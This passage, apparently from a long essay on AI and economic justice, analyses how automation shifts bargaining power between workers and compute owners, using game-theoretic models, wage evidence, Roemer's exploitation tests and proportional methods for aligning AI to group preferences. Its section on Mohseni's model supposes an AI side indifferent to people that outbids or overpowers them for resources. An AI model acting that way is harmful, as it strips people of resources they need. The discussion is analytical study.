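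Cai is more hopeful that people's willingness to share can change. He treats the norm of reciprocity as a soft constraint on what a society can sustain, and argues that institutions for sharing risk can foster a more generous norm. If owners came to accept such a norm, they might support people who can never repay them. This support would be compatible with stability because what the owners want would have changed, but a designer could not assume that change.

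Vanderschraaf's theory gives the workers one further claim. According to UC Merced's description of his book *Strategic Justice*, just conventions should survive renegotiation when technology changes. How much there would be to divide after AI depends on where the renegotiation starts. If the owners can withdraw safely with their compute, cooperation produces no surplus for the workers to share. Vanderschraaf starts instead from a free-for-all in which nobody respects anyone's property. Owners could lose a great deal there, so they would benefit if 900 people left their machines alone. But, as Eriksson points out, self-interested people will pay others to obey the law only in proportion to the damage those others could do. The workers' claim would shrink if AI also guarded the machines.

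## The case that people will keep outside options worth protecting

The defenders of stability discussed so far mostly accept that AI could leave workers with almost nothing to bargain with. Some economists doubt this. They expect people's labor to stay valuable even if AI can do every job, and they point out that workers who dislike the AI economy might be able to live without it. If these economists are right, a stable target will have to give ordinary people a decent living, because they could otherwise get one by leaving.

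### Why pay need not fall to zero

The best-known argument relies on comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in court. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, summarizes the economics writer Noah Smith's version, which holds that most people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI is better than them at every task, because the amount of AI is limited.

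In the thousand-person economy, a unit of compute produces 10 and does the work of ten people, so each person's work frees compute that can produce 1. If inventors found uses in which a unit of compute produced 50, replacing a worker would take compute that could produce 5 elsewhere. The worker's pay could then rise to 5, but only if people valued the worker's task at least that much.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this leads in the long run. He assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit and that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Some jobs may take so much compute that people keep doing them.

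Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either doing more of it or paying ever more for it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and national security. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Hospitality, arts and crafts, judicial work and perhaps academic economics could be supplementary. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If AI did only some of the bottleneck work, compute would accumulate there while the rest held back growth, so moving some compute to the remaining bottlenecks would raise output.

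Suppose 100 nurses and 100 translators each do one unit of work, and output is 4 × √(nursing × translation), so both kinds of work are bottlenecks. Output is then 400, and in a competitive market each worker earns 2.

If someone else now adds 10,000 units of compute, and one unit can replace a translator and four can replace a nurse, the economy has the equivalent of 10,500 units. The best plan devotes half of them to each kind of work, and the formula then gives an output of 10,500. Output is now compute + 4 × nurses + translators, so a nurse now earns 4 and a translator earns 1. As in the thousand-person economy, output used to depend on multiplying the inputs and now depends on adding them.

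| | Output | Pay per nurse | Pay per translator | Total wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 | 2 | 2 | 400 | 100% |
| AI can translate but not nurse | 4,020 | 20.1 | 0.2 | 2,030 | 50% |
| AI can do both | 10,500 | 4 | 1 | 500 | 4.8% |
| AI can do both, 100 times the compute | 1,000,500 | 4 | 1 | 500 | 0.05% |

The last two rows illustrate Restrepo's main results. Pay settles at the value of the compute needed to replace the worker, and labor's share of income approaches zero as compute grows. In his model, pay does not fall just because AI needs less compute to do the work. If both jobs came to need a tenth as much compute, each unit of compute would produce ten times as much, and pay would stay at 4 and 1.

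The cap also applies to pay in supplementary work. If people in these jobs earned more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, employers would use the compute. Employers still hire people for these jobs because enough people already do them to keep pay below that cost.

Pay can keep rising if AI also does research. Restrepo's formula for that case multiplies all output, including what workers add, by a level of technology that improves as compute grows. If his parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find were 2 and compute grew by 20 percent a year, pay would grow by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent, so labor's share would still tend to zero.

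### A coalition of workers leaves

Restrepo also proves that workers as a whole earn at least as much after AGI as they did before AI. The proof relies on an imagined "no-AGI zone" in which some workers go back to producing things the old way.

1. Take a small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, such as one nurse and one translator, and move it into the zone.
2. The model assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a smaller copy of the economy produces proportionally less. The pair therefore makes what it made before AI, which is 4.
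3. The rest of the economy loses what the pair was adding. In a competitive market, that equals the pair's pay, which is 5.
4. A competitive economy already arranges production to get the most output, so the move cannot raise the total. The pair's pay must therefore be at least 4.

In cooperative game theory, the pair is a coalition with a worth v(S) of at least 4, and it would block any division that gave it less. The option of founding the zone protects the pair even if nobody founds it. This protection doesn't depend on competition. If one person owned all the compute, no rival would bid total wages up to 500, but a stable division would still have to give the 200 workers 400.

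The guarantee covers total wages, not each person's wage. AI cuts the translators' pay from 2 to 1. They would like the old economy back, but they cannot rebuild it without nurses. One nurse and one translator together make 4 in the zone, but a nurse now earns 4 without a translator. No other mix of nurses and translators would beat market pay either.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to the paper in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, whereas AGI would arrive in an economy that has already automated part of its work. The second row of the table shows such an economy. AI can translate but not nurse, so translation is abundant, nursing is scarce and a nurse earns 20.1. Once AI can also nurse, a nurse earns 4. Total wages stay above the 400 that Restrepo's result guarantees, but they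 fall by three-quarters.

Restrepo himself describes drops of this kind. When the pace of automation depends on better algorithms rather than more compute, automating a skill's last task always lowers the pay for that skill. Workers who left could recreate the second row only if they took the compute with them, and it belongs to someone else.

### Land, energy and old machines

In the thousand-person economy, AI reduced pay from 1.67 to 1. This does not contradict Restrepo's proof, which assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. The old economy in that example also needed machines, and the workers owned none, so they could not recreate it by leaving.

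If the workers held 25 of the 100 old machines, they could on their own produce 10 times the square root of (25 × 900), or 1,500, which is exactly what they earned in total before AI. With a quarter of the machines they would produce half the old output, but they would keep all of it instead of giving half to the owners. Any stable division would then have to give them at least 1,500. The owners could provide this protection at no cost, because in the example they scrap the machines anyway.

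The protection is cheap only because nobody else wants the machines. Suppose that instead of machines, the economy has a fixed supply of 100 plots of land, which both workers and AI can farm. Owners put compute into farming until another unit would add no more there than elsewhere. The rent on a plot rises from 15 to 25, and a worker's pay falls to 1.

If the workers left and rented 25 plots, they would do best with 625 of them on the land and the other 275 making 1 each elsewhere, for a total of 1,525. After paying 625 in rent, they would keep 900, or 1 each, and would gain nothing by leaving. If they already owned the 25 plots, they would keep the whole 1,525.

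Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other finite resources. He replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, that total income from everything except compute would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example with land, this income rises from 3,000 to 3,400, but the workers own no land, so what they receive falls from 1,500 to 900. The reply therefore holds mainly for people who own property.

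Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as a possible limit on growth, and say that Restrepo's results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. Smith makes an exception to his own argument on similar grounds. According to Mohseni, Smith says that if people can turn energy into computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. Comparative advantage ensures that a worker can earn something, but that wage may not buy food grown on land that a data center could use.

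### Demand for human service

People may also want some things done by other people. Mohseni cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who holds that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about one another. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Fans value human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to say how much compute would replace a sprinter.

Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. On this view, a preference for people makes them more expensive to replace, which raises the cap on their pay but doesn't remove it.

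If Restrepo is wrong about some services, workers' pay depends heavily on how demand for those services grows. Suppose the 100 owners always spend a tenth of their income on services that only people can provide. That comes to 10,000, or about 11 for each of the 900 workers, more than six times their pay before AI. Their pay would also grow with the economy, and labor's share would settle near 10 percent instead of falling to zero. But if each owner wants only two human performers, 900 people compete for 200 jobs, which keeps the pay near 1.

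The evidence partly supports the more hopeful case. Thompson and colleagues cite research showing that people spend more of their income on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. Restrepo's assumption of constant returns rules out such shifts. People do much of this work today, but the research doesn't show whether buyers would insist on a person if AI did the work better.

### Higher pay with less leverage

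Workers can lose bargaining power even when their pay rises. AI doubles the nurses' total pay from 200 to 400. But before AI, they could have stopped all production by leaving together, whereas now leaving would reduce production by only 400, the amount they already earn.

Restrepo ends his paper on this point. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," he writes, whereas in the AGI world nobody would miss us. In the example, losing half the nurses and half the translators would have halved output before AI, but would reduce it by about 2 percent afterward.

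Stability guarantees the workers with 25 old machines their old standard of living, in an economy more than thirty times as rich. But the owners would lose nothing if these workers left, so the workers have no leverage to ask for more. This could affect their political position as well as their pay. The no-AGI zone is therefore a good answer to the fear that AI will make workers poorer than they are now, but it doesn't address the complaint that they will get almost none of the gains.

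### If the stronger side can make leaving worse

The zone also protects people only if the rest of the economy does not interfere with it. Mohseni models a case in which it may interfere, where humans and AI systems bargain over one unit of resources. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other party, so the model also applies to workers and owners of compute.

Human welfare depends on the share of resources people get and on how productive AI makes those resources. The AI side reaches full output only if people receive enough to keep their labor and institutions going. Without that labor and those institutions, it produces a fraction θ (theta) of full output. Mohseni calls this fraction the AI side's independence. The two sides divide the resources using a version of Nash's rule that allows for unequal bargaining power.

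If the AI side doesn't care about people, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources, because that is all it gains from their cooperation. Suppose AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, so that people need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as before. If θ is 0.7, the AI side would give up as much as 0.3, so a deal could leave people better off than before. If θ is 0.9, it would give up at most 0.1, which would leave people with at best about 62 percent of their former welfare.

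As in the core, this limit is people's marginal contribution as a fraction of the AI side's output. The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability raises what the AI gains from cooperation and what it can do alone in the same proportion.

People could get more than this if they could do damage when bargaining fails. If they could destroy another 15 percent of the AI side's potential output, the most the AI side would give up at θ = 0.9 would rise from 0.1 to 0.25, more than the fifth people need. But this leverage depends on the share of AI's potential output that people can destroy, so it shrinks as output grows unless people can do more damage too.

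In Restrepo's no-AGI zone, people who leave can go back to producing as they did before AI. Mohseni's main objection is that they may end up worse off than before, because they could lose a conflict or the AI side could outbid them for land, energy and materials. Both sides could then accept a peaceful bargain that leaves people poorer than if AI had never existed. Mohseni grants that people keep their old standard of living if AI can achieve its goals without taking anything they have. In both papers, then, the value of living apart depends on whether people can keep the resources they need for it.

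Mohseni also answers the argument from comparative advantage. What people add must be worth more than the share they need, and they receive that value only if the AI side cannot get it elsewhere. If several identical groups can supply it, each gets only its outside option, as with compute supervisors whom any other worker could replace. In a computed example, a small group that controls something AI depends on stays better off than it was before AI until AI is almost independent, while everyone else has to rely on AI's goodwill much earlier.

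Once AI needs nothing from people, only goodwill keeps them as well off as before. In the model, goodwill is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI side puts on human welfare. If people need a fifth of the resources, the required weight is at least 0.76 when AI's capability is 10 and at least 0.97 when it is 100. These figures depend on the units. Mohseni claims only that the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows, and this holds only if AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's.

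The paper assumes the trends that drive its conclusion. Mohseni supposes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains harder, suffers less from conflict and can do people more harm. He supports this partly by analogy with American horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But he accepts that people might keep finding new tasks that AI depends on, so AI might continue to need them. The paper therefore makes a strong case for what follows if AI stops needing people, but offers weaker support for the claim that this will happen.

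### Wages and jobs in late 2026

Workers' share of output in the US nonfarm business sector fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4 percent in the year to June. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Some researchers trace the decline in labor's share to decades of automation, and average pay fell partly because well-paid industries were cutting jobs while hotels, restaurants and health care were hiring.

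In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), two researchers at the asset manager Apollo, tried to isolate the effect of AI. They used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to find the occupations that use AI most, then compared how pay and employment changed after 2023 in those occupations and in others. Their data covered 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations that use AI most, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimate that the slower wage growth costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, and suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

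Only 11 of the occupations counted as heavy users, so the result could easily reflect something else that happened to those jobs. 凤凰网 reports that Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute found the sample too small to be convincing. He added that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other workers, whose rising pay would make programmers' pay look worse by comparison. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet of a significant effect on wages in any industry or group, though he thought evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs was growing.

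*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides some of that evidence, using monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assisting with it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology firms.

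Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly through jobs rather than pay, while Edlich and Slok found the opposite. The results may differ partly because a fall in hiring among the youngest workers barely changes an occupation's total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used far more detailed data, so the effect on young workers' employment seems better established than the effect on wages.

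The economist David Autor warns that exposure to a technology doesn't predict whether pay or employment will fall. He and Neil Thompson compared two occupations that computers changed over the past 40 years. The number of accounting clerks fell 32 percent while their pay rose 39 percent. The number of inventory clerks rose 175 percent while their pay fell 13 percent. Autor says the outcome depends on whether technology takes over the expert part of a job or makes the job easier to enter.

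AI could weaken workers' bargaining position before it replaces many of them. In October, the European Central Bank's chief economist, Philip Lane, said AI had not yet changed labor-market trends, according to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), a German news report. But hiring was weak, and wages had not caught up with inflation, which was twice the bank's 2 percent target. Lane said AI's potential to replace some workers could also weaken their bargaining power and reduce labor's share of income.

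*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models another way AI could hurt workers who keep their jobs. Suppose careful work always produces 10, while minimal effort produces 10 only half the time. Careful work costs the worker 3 in effort and minimal effort costs 1. The employer can't observe effort, so she has to pay 4 for success to make careful work worthwhile for the worker, and she earns 6. AI then cuts the two effort costs to 2.9 and 0.2. Minimal effort is now so much easier that she would have to pay 5.4 for careful work, which would leave her 4.6. She earns 4.8 by accepting minimal effort and paying 0.2 on average. Both end up worse off, as her profit falls from 6 to 4.8 and the worker's pay minus effort falls from 1 to 0.

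If the worker's outside option were worth 1, minimal effort would cost the employer 1.2 and leave her only 3.8, so she would keep the better job. Outside options can therefore matter a great deal even while employers still need people. This result is theoretical, and Fahn and colleagues do not estimate how many jobs it affects.

The present economy is still far from the outcome in the thousand-person example, where AI cuts the workers' share from 50 percent to 0.9 percent. Labor's share in the United States is 52.8 percent, close to where that example starts, and output would still collapse if most people stopped working. The present economy looks more like the second row of the table, in which AI can do some kinds of work but not others. We can infer little from current wages about what comes after that, because in the example a nurse earned the most just before AI could do nursing.

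## The case for giving everyone an equal right of withdrawal

Workers who own some of the old machines can claim more, because they can take those machines with them if they leave. A group's claim therefore depends on the withdrawal rule as well as on technology. A designer could keep the stability test and change the rule. Under an equal right of withdrawal, a departing group takes an equal share of all common assets for each of its members, whoever holds those assets now.

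The thousand-person economy after AI has 10,000 units of compute, or 10 per person. If all of it is held in common, a worker who leaves takes 10 units, which produce 100, and adds 1 by working. An owner, who does no work in this example, takes 10 units and produces 100. Cooperation still yields no surplus, so the core still contains only one division, which now gives each worker 101 and each former owner 100. Total output is 100,900, as before.

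The rule's result depends heavily on which assets are listed as common. If only 30 percent of the compute were common, each person would take 3 units of it, and each owner would also keep 70 units of their own. A worker would then get 31 and an owner 730.

### Roemer's family of withdrawal rules

The economist John Roemer developed this idea in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982). Marxists had traditionally looked for exploitation in the relationship between employer and worker, but Roemer thought its source was the unequal and unfair ownership of productive assets (*Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, Roemer 1992).

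Roemer tests for exploitation by imagining that a group can leave society on certain terms. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation*, he connects this test to the core. Each set of terms defines a game, and a group counts as exploited if it could block the existing distribution of income in that game. The core contains the distributions under which no group is exploited.

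Different terms of withdrawal identify different kinds of exploitation. Levi and North (1982), in *Toward a property-rights theory of exploitation*, discuss three kinds that Roemer called feudal, capitalist and socialist. In the feudal test, which corresponds to the ordinary core, a group leaves with only what it already owns, so serfs are exploited if they would do better by keeping their own plots and no longer working for a lord. In the capitalist test, the group leaves with its own labor and skills and an equal share of all transferable property. In the socialist test, it gets an equal share of skills as well.

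| What a departing group takes | Worker before AI | Owner before AI | Worker after AI | Owner after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own property and labor (feudal test) | 1.67 | 15 | 1 | 1,000 |
| An equal share of machines or compute, and its own labor (capitalist test) | 3.17 | 1.50 | 101 | 100 |
| An equal share of everything, including labor (socialist test) | 3 | 3 | 100.9 | 100.9 |

An equal claim to the machines would have almost doubled a worker's income before AI, but an equal claim to the compute multiplies it by 101 after AI. The choice between the capitalist and socialist tests no longer matters much, because labor and skill now produce so little of total output.

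Roemer also considered a different reading of a fair share, which gives people assets in proportion to the labor they perform rather than equally. Since the workers do all the labor in the example, they would take all the compute and get about 112 each, and the former owners would get nothing. The rule would also leave out anyone who could no longer find work.

### When the owners no longer need the workers

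Roemer's definition of capitalist exploitation has three conditions. A group is exploited by the rest of society if

1. the group would be better off leaving with its equal share of productive property,
2. the rest would be worse off leaving with their equal share, and
3. the rest would be worse off if the group left with only what it now owns.

All three hold before AI. The workers earn 1,500 in total and could make about 2,846 with 90 of the 100 machines. The owners also earn 1,500, but without the workers they would make nothing, whether they had 10 machines or all 100.

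After AI, the first two conditions hold by a much wider margin. If the workers left with an equal share of compute, their income would rise from 900 to 90,900 and the owners' would fall from 100,000 to 10,000. But the third condition fails, because the owners would still make 100,000 if the workers left with only their labor. So by this definition, the workers are no longer exploited, even though AI has made them poorer.

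The third condition rules out exploitation between groups that have no contact. Roemer sometimes used only the first two, and Veneziani (2008), in *Exploitation, inequality, and power*, points out that under those alone, one isolated island would count as exploiting another simply because it has more resources. Owners and workers after AI are almost in that position, but a slight dependence is enough to change the result. If people and AI still do some things better together, and this adds 3,000 to output, each owner gets 1,015 and would lose 15 if the workers left. The workers then count as exploited again, although their main disadvantage, the lack of compute worth about 100 to each of them, is almost the same in both cases.

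In *A Neo-Marxist class analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) says that exploiters benefit from other people's deprivation, keep them away from productive resources, and take the fruits of their labor. When a privileged group meets only the first two conditions, he calls the result "nonexploitative economic oppression". This describes the example after AI quite well. The owners are rich because the workers have no claim to the compute, but they don't live off the workers' labor.

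Wright's comparison of two colonial histories shows why this could be worse for the workers than exploitation. European settlers took land from indigenous people in both southern Africa and North America. In South Africa, the settlers came to depend on indigenous people as farm laborers and miners. Wright argues that settlers in North America could respond to resistance with genocide because they did not depend on indigenous labor.

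Exploited people have some power because they control how hard they work. Wright says employers have to pay for supervision or make concessions to win workers' consent, since human beings are conscious agents, "not robots". An employer with robots can avoid much of this. Wright also thought that exploiters need propaganda that wins over the people they exploit, whereas oppressors who need nothing from their victims need it mainly to quiet their own consciences.

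### Equal shares of a public budget

An equal share of compute is easy to picture because each person can use it separately. But a shared AI also makes choices that apply to everyone, such as which requests it refuses. Economists have applied a version of the core for such public goods to participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how a city spends part of its money. In this version, a departing group controls a share of the budget proportional to its size. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) gives a simple form of the condition, in which a plan is in the core if no alternative has a share of supporters larger than the share of the budget it would cost.

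Suppose 1,000 residents have $1 million to spend. Six hundred care only about parks and 400 only about libraries. A majority vote would give everything to parks. Under the proportional rule, the library supporters control $400,000, so they would block any plan that spent less than that on libraries. The park supporters control $600,000 and would likewise block any plan that spent less than that on parks, so the only stable plan gives $600,000 to parks and $400,000 to libraries.

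One way to find such a plan is to use a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each person has their own prices for public projects and everyone chooses the same plan at those prices. Suppose each resident has $1,000. A park supporter pays one six-hundredth of the cost of parks and nothing for libraries, so they can afford $600,000 of parks. A library supporter pays one four-hundredth of the cost of libraries and nothing for parks, so they can afford $400,000 of libraries. At these prices, nobody can afford a plan they like better than the stable one.

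The argument that such a plan is in the core resembles the one for market outcomes.

1. If every member of a group preferred another plan, it would cost each of them more than $1,000 at their own prices, or they would have chosen it.
2. Their payments for it would therefore add up to more than the group's share of the budget.
3. The prices are set so that all residents' payments for a project never exceed its cost. The preferred plan must then cost more than the group's share, so the group cannot afford it.

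Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that a Lindahl equilibrium exists under mild conditions and lies in the core. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) extends the result to public budgets. In Foley's model, a group that withdrew used its own wealth. The withdrawal rule sets equal budgets, but the same mathematics would work if it gave the rich larger ones.

Public goods can also give people a reason to stay together when they no longer need one another's labor. Suppose the city could build a swimming pool, and every dollar spent on it was worth 80 cents to each resident. Spending the whole million on the pool would be worth $800,000 to each of them. That plan is stable, because the park supporters could get only $600,000 worth of parks with their share of the budget, and the library supporters could get even less.

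The proportional rule also removes one of the core's main defects, that it can be empty. The core was empty in the three-person voting game because any two people could take everything. If a pair may take only two-thirds, equal shares are stable. When people can divide a budget finely, Foley's result guarantees a stable plan. For electing a committee with a fixed number of seats, nobody knew whether the core could be empty until Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that it always contains at least one committee.

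In these elections, voters approve as many candidates as they like. If 100 voters fill 10 seats, a group of 30 can claim three seats. The group blocks a committee if it can name three candidates such that each person in the group approves of more of those three than of the committee's ten members.

The proof gives each voter one unit of imaginary money, which they divide between the winners they approve and a reserve at least as large as their biggest payment. No winner may collect more than 10, and the supporters of any losing candidate must have less than 10 in reserve combined. Suppose 30 voters preferred some set of three candidates to the current winners. If they paid any current winners among the three as before, and gave their whole reserve to each loser among the three that they approved, each voter would pay at least one unit, or 30 in total. But the three candidates together can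 collect less than 30, so no such group exists. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found a voting rule that always allows these payments, and proved that it works. The proof checker Lean has verified that the core is never empty, so if people voted on which ten principles an AI should follow, there would always be a stable set.

### Proportional guarantees in AI alignment

Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to predict these judgments, and the developer trains the AI to give answers that this model rates highly. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), looks for answers that no competing set of answers would beat on average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither method protects minorities. If slightly more than half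 of people prefer one of two answers, both methods produce that answer every time.

Their own method starts with an upper limit on the share of people who could have each answer as their favorite. If only 40 percent prefer an answer to some rival, at most 40 percent can have it as their favorite. The AI then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its limit, so if people split 60–40 between two answers, the AI gives the more popular one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent.

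For each answer, Kim and colleagues divided how often the AI gives it by the share of people who like it best, and they used the lowest ratio as their measure of protection. On rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people, the standard methods scored 0 and theirs scored 0.49, but the chance that a person would prefer the chosen movie to a random one fell from 78 to 60 percent. When a small language model learned different answering styles, the score improved less, from 0.38 to 0.50, with almost no tradeoff. They also proved that no method using only pairwise comparisons can guarantee a ratio above 2 divided by the number of options, which is 0.1 for 20 movies.

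This guarantee covers only people's favorite answers, but *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the core itself. Its system chooses a statement on a disputed issue by lottery. A group with 30 percent of the people controls 30 percent of the probability, and it blocks the lottery if it could use that share alone to make some members better off and none worse off. The system uses the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's expected satisfaction, which is always in the core.

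In a simulation with 81 possible statements, no group could block this lottery. A rule that maximized total satisfaction became very easy to block as the simulated people grew more polarized. But the lottery's guarantee applies before the draw, so the statement drawn may still please only some people. Blair and Larson found a fairly low correlation between the model's estimates of people's views and the ratings those people gave. They recommend using the statements to inform a discussion instead of treating them as decisions.

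*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for a single statement. A group of 30 percent of the people can veto a statement if all its members prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives to it. In tests on simulated preferences, ordinary voting rules sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard. Language models asked to write common-ground statements did well, unless the model was a poor match for the population.

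The strength of a group's veto depends on the model that generates the alternatives. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Any minority larger than 1 percent could veto the insult. But if the model wrote insults half the time, the targets would need to be a majority to veto them. Whoever chooses the model therefore decides how much protection a minority gets.

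Protecting groups is also harder because people belong to several at once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee about average satisfaction covers the whole population but not its subgroups. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can solve the problem separately for each. The paper considers how to protect overlapping groups together, using models that already adapt to each user's settings and history.

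All of these methods give people equal weight, so a user without any compute has as much influence as an owner. But that influence is limited to a model's outputs. The developer still decides whether to adopt such a method and how much compute each user gets.

### Universal basic capital and public compute

A government could give people an equal claim to the compute itself by handing out ownership. Under universal basic capital, everyone would receive a stake in productive assets and live partly on the returns. With public compute, the government would own data centers and let each person use or rent out an equal allotment. It could also give each person the same number of permits for running compute, so anyone who wanted more than their share would have to rent permits from others.

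Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) review these and other proposals in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect the supply of physical capital, such as compute and robots, to limit growth once AI can do all essential work, and capital's share of income to approach 100 percent. Only policies that redistribute the ownership of this capital, or the income from it, would then reduce inequality much. They favor universal basic capital, or a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxes on capital.

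What a worker gets depends on whether the entitlement is a fixed amount of compute or a fixed fraction of the total. If each person in the thousand-person economy received 10 units of compute and the total later grew tenfold, a worker would still get 101, compared with 1,001 under a permanent claim to a thousandth of all compute.

Ownership today is nowhere near equal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report these figures for the United States:

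| What people have | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | well over 0.9 |

In the thousand-person economy, where a tenth of the people own all the compute in equal amounts, the coefficient for compute is 0.9, so the example is no more unequal than American share ownership. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stock in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and a cheap house does nothing to help produce AI. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of AI services to be more concentrated than that of other capital, because frontier models are so expensive to train that a few companies dominate the market.

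A fund that bought stock market shares for everyone would also leave out private companies. According to Trammell and Patel, these companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They include many AI startups, and ordinary savers can't easily invest in them.

Equal shares might not stay equal either. Trammell and Patel expect people who save more, or who can invest on better terms, to pull steadily ahead once nearly all income comes from capital. If one person's holdings grow by 10 percent a year and another's by 5 percent, the first will have about ten times as much after 50 years. Since a single handout would not be enough to keep shares equal, a government could prevent people from selling their stakes, or tax the largest fortunes and redistribute the proceeds.

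The effect of an equal right also depends on who counts as "everyone". Suppose all 100 owners and 100 of the workers live in one country, and the other 800 workers live in another. If the first country shares its compute equally among its residents, its workers get 501 each, while those abroad still get 1. An equal right for everyone in both countries would require the first country to give up four-fifths of its compute.

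Sharing could also discourage people from building more compute. A private owner will spend 2 on a unit of compute that produces 10. If the unit becomes common property once it is running, the builder gets back only 0.01. Under full sharing, the public would have to pay for new compute collectively. A partial claim, such as the 30 percent in the earlier example, would leave private owners more reason to invest.

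### A right without the power to use it

In the ordinary core, v(S) describes something a group can actually do. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) makes this point about federated learning, where organizations that could train a better model with their own resources will stop contributing to the shared one. The workers in the thousand-person economy can't leave with 9,000 units of compute because the owners hold all of it, so someone else has to enforce the workers' right to 101.

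So the equal division is stable only under the new rule. Under the old rule, each former owner gets 100 but could make 1,000 by leaving, for example by moving the compute abroad. The practical argument for stability was that nobody would have a reason to build a rival system. An equal right of withdrawal gives the owners a strong reason to build one, unless a government can stop them from taking the compute with them. A majority of voters might tax the compute instead, but that also depends on enforcement.

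The core also contributes very little to the moral argument. When cooperation yields no surplus, each person gets exactly what their share of the assets and their own labor produce. The division is nearly equal because the rule started from equal shares. In one of Roemer's examples, Andrea has a big machine and Bob has a small one on which he could support himself. Bob chooses to work for Andrea because he can earn the same living with less effort, and she lives off the profits. Roemer considers Bob exploited, but acknowledges that this verdict depends on the original distribution being unjust.

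According to Veneziani, Roemer argued that unequal ownership is unjust because it comes either from past robbery and plunder or from things people deserve no credit for, such as luck and the saving habits society gave them. Many people would reject at least part of this argument, particularly for compute that somebody recently paid to build. The equal rule therefore loses stability's advantage of seeming to require little moral agreement.

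Defenders of an equal right of withdrawal can reply that the ordinary rule relies on an entitlement too. Owners can leave with their compute partly because courts and police keep other people away from it. If a state enforced equal claims just as reliably, workers could actually leave with 10 units each. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the ordinary core is morally neutral, but it doesn't show that a state would or should enforce equal claims.

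Even where a state does enforce them, the core limits what each person can receive to what their equal share and their own work add to the total. Suppose 100 people are too ill to work and need 150 each to live. They would get only 100 each. Raising this to 150 would take about 5.6 from the 101 that each other person gets, and those people would block it because they could leave with their own equal shares. Veneziani cites the philosopher Will Kymlicka's objection that Roemer's test makes compulsory support for children or people in need look like exploitation of those who pay for it. Giving the sick 150 has to be justified by their needs, because even an equal right of withdrawal can't justify it.

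## The case for replacing stability with fair claims

Someone who is too ill to work and needs 150 to live can't get it by threatening to leave, even with an equal right of withdrawal. Many philosophers think such a threat is the wrong basis for the claim anyway, because bargaining power has no moral weight. In their view, an AI target should depend on what people can fairly claim, whether or not others would lose anything if they left.

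### Rawls, Nussbaum and Scanlon on bargaining power

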